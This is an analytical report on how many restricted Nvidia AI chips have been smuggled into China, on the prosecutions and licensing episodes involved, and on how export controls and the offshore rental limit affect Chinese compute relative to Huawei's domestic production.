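The agreement between the diversion and resale estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and both estimates draw on much of the same newspaper reporting. The resale estimate would also have been compatible with a wide range of diversion totals, because the assumed sales per dealer vary by a factor of nearly 60.

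### Why other estimates are lower

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Its model included shell companies that buy modest quantities from resellers, and working cloud companies that order in bulk and send on part of what they receive. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s for sale, though CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

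ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that the chips smuggled in 2025 were equivalent to 312,000 H100s. It added the 140,000 chips from 2024, counting each as one H100, for a total of 452,000.

| Quantity | Earlier estimate (90% interval) | Epoch AI's estimate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
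| H100e, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates differ more on which chips smugglers carried than on how many. Epoch AI's chip counts are higher than the earlier ones by 24% for 2024 and 30% for 2025, but its figures in H100 equivalents (H100e) are 54% higher in both years. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried fewer old A100s in 2024 and that about half of the chips they carried in 2025 were Blackwells. The Supermicro indictment and Financial Times reporting both support the Blackwell assumption.

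New cases also change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's simulation gave 240,000 H100e for 2025 before the Supermicro charges became public, and that indictment raised the estimate by 30%. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model for its resale estimate. Their broad agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate counts would be. American officials believe smugglers have moved more than 115,000 chips into China, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. This minimum is consistent with all three central estimates.

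### Customs and procurement records

Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that is independent of press reports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have a strong reason to mislead officials in the country the chips are leaving and much less reason to mislead officials in China. At the average price of the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e.

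The gap could have innocent causes. An importing country often records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where they are going next, which might be Hong Kong or Singapore. Also, not every server contains an AI chip. But if even half the gap consists of smuggled AI servers, this one country supplied about 90,000 H100e, which makes the lowest estimates of total smuggling hard to believe.

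Counts of chips named in official documents are far lower. C4ADS, a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, often as part of much larger orders. In trade data, C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That is about 0.5% of the value of the alleged Supermicro diversion. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its figures are of little use for estimating the whole trade. They are better evidence about the buyers, most of which had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

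Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. He found that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the Chinese military from getting advanced American chips. About 500 of the records show military units seeking Nvidia hardware between 2019 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of those requests predate the controls, and a request does not prove that the chips arrived. Still, the records fit the earlier argument that controls are weakest against military buyers.

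### Hao Global, Supermicro and Megaspeed

By mid-November 2026, the Justice and Commerce departments under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. Prosecutors have proved much more in some of the best-known cases than in others.

The case of Hao Global, a Texas shell company, is small but has firm evidence. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping documents and more than $50 million in transfers linked to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors called it the first conviction in an AI chip diversion case, and the court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

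The $160 million overstates what Hsu delivered. Prosecutors said they had stopped about $100 million worth of chips from going overseas. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, worth about $60 million at the usual price of $34,000 each. Investigators stopped most of the chips in this case, but only because they caught Hsu while he was still shipping.

The Supermicro case is about 16 times larger. In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Prosecutors have not charged the company itself. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His sentencing is due in September 2027, and Chang is a fugitive (Tom's Hardware,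 *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Liaw pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to start on November 2, 2026, and news reports in early December gave no verdict.

It is uncertain how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went there, and specifically alleges deliveries of $510 million in April and May 2025. American officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer, a Bangkok company, lacked the data-centre space for what it bought. Engadget reports that Nvidia told Bloomberg a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "not a 'red flag' to be feared".

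Nobody has charged Megaspeed with anything. Suspicion rests largely on a count by Bloomberg. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in data centres that Nvidia did not visit, or with another owner. BIS put the company on its Entity List because of a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that the hardware had left his country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

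In early December the US criminal investigation was still open, and prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*.

Internal records suggest that Megaspeed's business was larger than it had appeared, but they do not establish where its chips went. Reuters found 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth $13.3 billion, as reported in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). That sum includes deposits and loans as well as equipment orders, so it does not measure purchases alone. Some of the largest entries are for computing power in overseas data centres and involve Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The records do not show hardware reaching China, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts*.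 BIS put Apex on the Entity List, which Alibaba calls an error because Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

The rough version of the diversion estimate gives a total of about 430,000 H100e if none of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China, and 785,000 if all of them did. The gap is this large because the estimate divides the known cases by a 25% detection rate, which multiplies any error in them by four.

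### What buyers pay

Smuggled chips sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, but individual deals vary more widely. One dealer sold hardware worth about $50 million for $103 million, a premium of 106%, while another sold $180 million worth for $230 million, a premium of 28%. In a deal that CNAS describes, a Chinese customer ordered servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. That is 47% above the usual price of $34,000, although the $50,000 also covers part of the rest of the server.

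Some Chinese buyers pay such prices for smuggled chips without a warranty, so they evidently see a need to smuggle, although Nvidia says that Huawei's progress has removed that need.

A high premium can reflect serious risks for smugglers or large profits, and the earlier break-even formula helps separate the two. If a chip costs $30,000 and the expected penalty is $3,000, smugglers would have to lose 27% of their chips for risk alone to justify a 50% premium, and 45% to justify a 100% premium. Hsu lost more than that once investigators caught him, but prosecutors allege that the Supermicro scheme ran for about two years from around October 2023. Much of the premium is probably profit, even allowing for freight and middlemen. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in just three reported cases, more than twice what BIS spent on export enforcement in a year.

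The premium therefore suggests that smugglers face only a weak deterrent. If they earn that much, others have a reason to join them, and competition should eventually push prices down. A falling premium would then be a bad sign for the controls, because it would suggest that smuggling had become easier (unless demand had fallen). Penalties have not obviously made smuggling less attractive. Lui faces up to 20 years in prison, but *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips.

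The premium is a modest obstacle for buyers. Paying 50% to 100% more for chips delays a company with a fixed budget by 1.7 to 2.9 months if effective compute grows 18-fold a year. It may not have hindered every buyer. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage at that time.

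### A third of China's compute, 3% of the world's

The estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e supports both the claim that the controls leak badly and the claim that they bind. China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production, and smuggling added roughly 55% to that, which shows that the border is poorly guarded. Smuggled chips made up about a fifth of China's compute at the low end of Epoch AI's range and more than half at the high end.

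The same quantity of smuggled compute is only about 3% of the world's AI compute, roughly what one American laboratory, xAI, had at the time. According to Epoch AI, customs data suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Smuggling has not come near to closing that gap, though the controls did not cause all of it.

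At 18-fold yearly growth, the lag formula converts the 55% increase into about 1.8 months, with a range of 0.9 to 3.5 months across the 90% interval. So smuggling may supply a third of China's compute and still shorten the delay by only about two months. A successful crackdown would restore no more than that, and less if buyers turned to offshore rental instead.

Counting chips rented abroad also lowers the smuggled share. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, of which just over 1 million were abroad. By its figures, smuggled chips made up only 16% of the total but still equalled China's legal chip imports.

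These averages probably understate how much smuggled chips help the best Chinese laboratories. According to CNAS, developers had disclosed the hardware for 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025, and just two of those were trained on Chinese chips. A laboratory that wants to train a leading model may gain much more from 10,000 smuggled Blackwells than from domestic chips with the same rated speed.

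### Clusters and missing customers

A count of smuggled chips does not measure how well they work together. In a large training run, one faulty part can hold up all the other chips. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that an Nvidia spokesman said the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products and called building a data centre from smuggled chips very difficult. Nvidia has an interest in saying this. ChinaTalk also doubts how usable the chips are in large clusters, but leaves open whether engineers outside Nvidia can fix them.

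For users of smuggled chips, diagnosing faults and keeping thousands of chips working together without the manufacturer's help is probably harder than replacing broken chips. If chips fail at the 0.45% a year in the study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 2,100 of an estimated 466,000 smuggled chips would need replacing each year.

The largest cases also don't fit FDD's picture of small, irregular batches. Many Chinese dealers sell a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time, but the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say reached China in two months of 2025 would contain about 16,000 chips, enough for a substantial cluster if one customer received them all. Bloomberg also found plans for dozens of data centres in western China that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. If most smuggled chips arrive in bulk, the controls do less to prevent Chinese buyers from building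 large clusters.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on purchases that never happened. No smuggling case results when a distributor turns away a suspicious order or a Chinese company decides the legal risk is too high. Epoch AI counts chips that arrived, so it leaves out diversions known to have failed. Its total could therefore be the same whether the controls had deterred the purchase of 10,000 chips or 5 million.

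A company deterred from smuggling chips may still get the compute by renting chips abroad. If the Apex contracts were for ordinary rental, a subsidiary of Alibaba, one of China's richest companies, was arranging to pay billions of dollars for chips that would stay in Southeast Asia. The controls would have kept those chips out of China, but Alibaba could still have used them.

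## What happened when the rules changed

Researchers can detect some of the purchases that the controls prevent by comparing sales just before and just after a rule changes. Economists call such a change a natural experiment. It works best when nobody expects it and nothing else changes at the same time, but changes to the chip rules seldom meet either condition. Chinese companies follow US policy closely, and their demand for AI chips has shifted about as fast as the rules have.

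### From the H800 to the H20

Until the autumn of 2022, Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's best AI chips. Restrictions on top Nvidia and AMD chips became public on September 1, five weeks before the full rule, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H800, which had slower links than an H100 but did AI arithmetic just as fast. So for a year the rule made large clusters less efficient but otherwise left Chinese buyers with much the same computing power. After the H20 ban of April 2025, the Hong Kong AI engineer Eugene Lee said in Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* that many large models still relied on previously purchased H100s and H800s for training.

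The correction of October 2023 forced Nvidia to reduce its chips' computing speed. An H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times faster than the resulting chip, the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Nikkei Asia puts the gap at tenfold for training and fivefold for running finished models. Chinese companies still bought the H20, and analysts estimated sales of about 1 million chips in 2024, worth around $12 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia's total sales to China rose from roughly $10 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 to $17 billion in the next.

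The 2023 rule failed if judged by sales, but it worked rather well at limiting how much computation the money bought. An H20 cost about $12,000 and provided about 0.15 H100e, so buyers paid $80,000 per H100e, against $34,000 for an H100. The $12 billion therefore bought about 150,000 H100e, when it would have bought about 350,000 in unrestricted chips. Buyers of H20s paid a premium of 135% per H100e, more than most buyers paid smugglers. This helps explain why smuggling continued while Nvidia was selling H20s legally. The smuggled H100s in the CNAS example cost $50,000 each and were still cheaper per unit of computation.

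H100e measures arithmetic, though, and memory often matters more for running finished models. The H20 had more memory than the H100, so the true premium was much smaller than 135% for companies that mainly needed to run such models. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed banning the H20, called the two chips comparable. That is fair for memory, but the H20 was much slower at arithmetic.

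With a fixed threshold, a chip designer also knows exactly how good a chip it may sell, and Nvidia twice designed chips that fell just within the limit. In July 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House panel on China, proposed a limit that would rise as Chinese factories improved. American companies could sell chips slightly better than the best China can mass-produce.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

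Chinese buyers expected the April 2025 ban. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had begun preparing the year before, and asked Nvidia to deliver around 1 million H20 chips, about a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. That nearly matched the $17.1 billion Nvidia made from sales of all products to China in the previous fiscal year, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese tech giants scamper to order $16B Nvidia AI chips*.

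| Period | Legal position | H20 sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Allowed | About $12 billion |
| Late January to late April 2025 | Allowed until April 9 | $4.6 billion |
| Late April to late July 2025 | Banned, with some licences from July | None |
| Late July to late October 2025 | Licences available | About $50 million |

Nvidia never delivered most of the rush orders. The licence requirement came on April 9, with no grace period. NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter by then. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. At the average pace of 2024, Nvidia would have sold about $2.4 billion worth in the same ten weeks, so the rush roughly doubled sales.

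Even that probably overstates the stockpiling. Nvidia launched the H20 in early 2024, so monthly sales late that year must have been above the annual average. DeepSeek's cheap and capable models also set off a boom in Chinese demand in January 2025, and Tencent began building them into WeChat in February. Some of the extra buying would have happened even if nobody had feared a ban. Still, a supplier's executive who met ByteDance and Alibaba after the rules changed said they were calm and "knew it was coming."

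In the three months after the H20 ban, smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips into China, the Financial Times found, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). Without a matching count for the months before, this figure can't show whether the ban pushed buyers onto the black market. CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 implies about $1.2 billion a quarter before the ban, if each chip cost as much as an H100. The smuggling after the ban also centred on the B200, a Blackwell chip that Washington had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, so smugglers had good reason to carry it even without the H20 ban.

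Smuggling could still have replaced much of the lost processing power. At the average price of the alleged Supermicro servers, $1 billion buys about 56,000 H100e, or 37,000 with a 50% markup. The H20s that Nvidia sold in its last quarter before the ban amounted to about 57,000 H100e. But those were some 380,000 chips, each with its own memory, so a few tens of thousands of B200s are a poor substitute for a company serving millions of users.

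Shortages appeared mostly in running models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes usage limits and dropped connections in the summer of 2025. Moonshot, a Beijing laboratory, acknowledged complaints that its new Kimi K2 model was very slow. A sudden surge in users strains any company's servers, so the ban may not have been the main cause.

The evidence on DeepSeek is also mixed. Mint cites a report that DeepSeek postponed a model to avoid similar trouble. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) says DeepSeek had failed to train the model on Huawei chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use. On that account, Beijing's industrial policy caused at least part of the delay.

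The US government began granting H20 licences in July 2025, but sales barely recovered. Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended that month. In the next quarter it sold about $50 million worth worldwide, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the last quarter before the ban. According to TrendForce, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress said large orders never materialised because of geopolitical tension and growing competition. The US government had announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds, but Fortune (2025) reported in August that it had published no regulation to that effect. Meanwhile, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and warned companies against buying the chip. The sales figures can't separate these causes, but they show that a government can stop a trade within days and be unable to restart it six months later.

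### Licences for H200s that mostly stayed away

The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20 at AI arithmetic. Chinese companies could not legally buy it before President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales. Nvidia and AMD then applied to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable MI325X chips.

BIS had approved sales of 879,868 of these chips by May 11, across 21 applications, according to records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November and described in Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reported. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. The applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the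 committee's chair, Brian Mast, calls fronts for smuggling. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both firms' addresses. It is unclear whether BIS approved sales through either firm.

The approved total is close to the legal maximum. In January, CNAS (2026) calculated that the cap of half of American sales would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated about 1 million H200s and perhaps another million H100s. McGuire also predicted that the rule would block most exports if officials applied it faithfully and few if they applied it loosely, and the approvals suggest that they applied it loosely.

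Yet hardly any chips arrived. About ten Chinese companies had clearance by May, but none had received an H200. The Daily Upside reported in the spring that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China and expected no data-centre sales there in the following quarter. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

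The State Department caused part of the delay by holding up licences in early 2026 while it pressed for tighter conditions. But Beijing was also restricting the trade. Chinese officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in December 2025 to ask how many H200s they needed, and considered allowing imports only to companies that also bought Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* notes that Chinese companies were preparing orders of up to $14 billion while their government told customs officers to block the chips. Beijing later authorised 400,000 H200s for the three largest buyers, fewer than half the number BIS went on to license.

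Low deliveries are therefore a poor measure of demand. Tom's Hardware reported that some companies considered the black market when H200s were stuck at the Chinese border. People smuggling H200s into China in 2026 may have been evading Chinese customs as much as American law, which makes it harder to use smuggling totals to measure American enforcement.

Grunewald, who co-wrote the study of ten verification methods, had forecast that China would acquire about 800,000 H100e in 2026, with a 90% interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million (converted from B300 chips at 2.5 H100e each). Legal H200s would supply about 60% of that, Huawei's Ascend chips about 25%, and smuggled chips and Ascends illegally made abroad the rest. The forecast implied about 480,000 H200s, which is low compared with what BIS approved and only slightly above what Beijing authorised. Without the H200s, and with no change in the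 other routes, the total drops to 320,000 H100e, below the bottom of the interval.

By August the outlook had reversed. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market that year, and called further H200 deliveries highly uncertain. Market share is a different measure from share of computing power, and it may leave out smuggled chips. Still, both comparisons suggest that the earlier forecast failed because it assumed an American licence was a fair guide to what China would import.

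The reversals on the H20 explain some of Beijing's reluctance. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach surveyed Chinese state media and policy commentary on whether to buy the H200. Opponents often cited the H20 as proof that Washington could withdraw a chip at any time. The newspaper Economic Daily argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the loss of trust. Wang and Delach write that the 2025 ban came without warning and left companies exposed, which seems to conflict with what Nikkei Asia heard from the largest buyers. The two accounts may describe different companies, since smaller firms in healthcare and education had also been buying AI servers and were less able to order a year's supply in advance.

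Distrust was only one of the objections. Commentators also wanted to reserve customers for Chinese chipmakers, and worried that programmers who worked with Nvidia's software would find it hard to switch later. Beijing might have limited H200 purchases for those reasons even if American policy had been steady. The episode does show that lifting an American control in 2026 no longer added much to China's compute, so estimates that assume Chinese companies would buy freely without controls now overstate the controls' effect.

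### The limit on offshore rental

Beijing had placed no comparable obstacle to using chips that stayed abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that offshore rental would supply 24% of China's compute by the end of the year and 31% a year later. The earlier figures from ChinaTalk imply a higher share, of more than a third. About three-quarters of the offshore capacity was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

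The leading developers relied on renting chips abroad more than average. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The companies could also rent chips in the United States, but probably preferred other countries because American officials can gather intelligence more easily at home.

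The limit of about 750 H100s that took effect on November 19, 2026 also covers non-Chinese companies that train models for Chinese ones, as Holland & Knight explains, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by using a front customer. A developer could still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. That might be enough for answering users' questions, but a large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly.

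Within days, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard. In The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, a property consultant in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre boom, described "a sudden chill amid a boom" and said investors had become more selective. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* expect demand to stay strong but shift towards American cloud companies. If they are right, much of the capacity will still exist, but American customers will replace Chinese ones, which would widen the gap in compute by giving American companies more and Chinese companies less.

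These reactions cannot be attributed to the rental limit alone. The same rule also introduced licences for ordinary chip shipments to those four countries, and BIS blacklisted Megaspeed the following week. The New York Times had reported that a Megaspeed subsidiary ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. YTL denies that its data centres helped transfer chips to Chinese customers. If Alibaba loses compute in Johor, either the new rule or the blacklisting could be the cause.

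### Moonshot and Z.ai

The most specific estimate of the rental limit's possible effect concerns Moonshot, which released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters, in the report published by The Standard, that the usual six months between major releases could stretch to twelve or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 might then slip to the middle of 2027. The person said computing capacity available in China could not make up the difference.

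This is one anonymous person's forecast, made about a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. Its size is at least plausible. With effective compute growing 18-fold a year, a six-month delay corresponds to a 4.2-fold shortage, or the loss of about three-quarters of a company's compute. Moonshot rents its training chips and prefers overseas providers, so it could lose that much. For China as a whole, losing 24% of compute costs only about 1.1 months, and losing the larger share that ChinaTalk's figures imply costs about two. A rule can therefore hit one leading laboratory hard and barely show up in a national total. (If every later interval also doubled, Moonshot would fall another six months behind with each release. The lag formula predicts that only if its shortage keeps getting worse.)

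Moonshot may have more chips than this account suggests. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes documents seen by Bloomberg that record a deal for 32 servers in China with banned chips. That would be only 256 chips at the usual eight per server. Moonshot disputes the documents.

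Moonshot's search for compute in Europe is weaker evidence of the rule's effect than it looks, because *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported it on November 6, almost two weeks before the rule took effect. Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for running models, though it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Moonshot has reportedly stepped up the search since then, but the rental limit also applies in Europe.

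Moonshot can also serve users through other companies, which can run its models on their own chips because it publishes the weights. In August it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi K3 for a share of the revenue. Mint suggests that scarce chips help explain why Chinese laboratories publish so many models. Hosting by other companies relieves a shortage of chips for running K3 but doesn't provide any for training K4.

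The delay at Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is so far even weaker evidence about the rental limit's effect. Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November, and was already behind schedule when Reuters reported on the delay a week after the rule began. One source blamed part of the delay on American laboratories' defences against distillation, and thought the new limits could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches others several times its size.

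In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (December 3, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that defences against distillation will affect intermediate releases first, because developers use other models' answers mainly to refine a model they have already trained. A shortage of compute should affect the large initial training runs behind flagship models. As a rough test, late flagships but regular smaller updates in 2027 would suggest that the rental limit is the cause, while delays to both would suggest that distillation defences matter more.

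The full cut-off that Moonshot fears may not happen. Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case. BIS used the same standard for the H200 and approved about a quarter of the chips companies requested.

### Stockpiles and rental contracts

A company that expects a ban on chips can buy early and use them for years, although they soon fall behind Nvidia's newest products. A ban's effect therefore depends heavily on how much notice companies get. The H20 ban took effect at once, before most of the rush orders had been delivered, but the memory rule of December 2024 left Samsung time to ship millions of memory stacks.

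Customers cannot stockpile rented computing time. When a contract ends or a data centre loses its permission, the customer keeps only the models it has already trained. A limit on rental should therefore affect customers sooner than a sales ban of the same size. However, customers can bring training runs forward before February. If they do, Chinese releases in early 2027 may arrive on time and provide little evidence of the rule's effect.

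Uncertainty also raises the price of compute while a trade is still legal. Before the new rule, Moonshot signed a $150 million contract for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and agreed to pay about half in advance, instead of the typical 15%, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). That meant paying about $75 million early instead of $22.5 million, for chips it would not have used until 2027 at the earliest. The newspaper takes the large advance as a sign of how badly Moonshot needed the chips, but the provider may also have wanted protection in case Washington changed the rules. Moonshot abandoned the deal when the rule came.

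## How quickly China is replacing foreign AI chips

The limit on offshore rental leaves Chinese companies more dependent on chips from Chinese designers and factories. Market share is a poor guide to how far these chips have replaced foreign ones, because it would reach 100% if imports stopped and Chinese factories made a single chip. By that measure, the replacement is nearly complete. TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers would have almost 90% of the high-end market in 2026, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put his company's share at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Better measures are how good the Chinese chips are, how many the factories make, and how many they could make without foreign parts.

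### From the Ascend 910 to the 950

Huawei designs most of these chips. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026) assumes that the company accounts for about 80% of the AI compute China produces. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, shipped an estimated 142,000, according to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (2026).

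TSMC made the first Ascend 910 in 2019, but American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC the following year. Huawei turned to SMIC but also kept getting dies from TSMC through intermediaries. The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, combines two logic dies in one package. Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory, and the 950DT has HBM. The table combines Epoch AI's figures with those in Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025).

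| Chip | Year | Rated speed (H100e) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910A | 2019 | 0.26 | 32 GB | 1.3 TB/s |
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 0.38 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.76 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

Huawei's 950 has a lower rated speed than the 910C when both are compared at 16-bit precision, because the 910C has no native 8-bit mode. Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, and Epoch AI thinks this was probably to improve yield, the share of dies that work. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

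Yield falls with size because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, with D of them per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area A has none is about e^(−A × D). In Epoch AI's illustration, a factory that gets a 70% yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would get 12% on a die of 800 square millimetres. On the same curve, the 910C's dies would yield about 18% and the 950's about 35%. A standard wafer has room for roughly 80 of the larger 910C dies or 143 of the smaller 950 dies, so it would produce 14 good dies for the 910C or 50 for the 950. Each 950 die is slower, but the greater number of good dies would more than double the computing power Huawei gets from a wafer.

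### Less than 4% of Nvidia's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, about four times as many. The average Nvidia chip in this estimate provides 3.9 H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power, 6.6 times the Ascend average of 0.59. Nvidia's total is therefore 23 million H100e, 26 times Huawei's 880,000. Huawei's share of the combined total is just under 4%, and it reaches only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

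By May 2026, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips for China, most of them H200s. Those chips would have supplied about as much compute as the whole year's output from Huawei's factories and suppliers.

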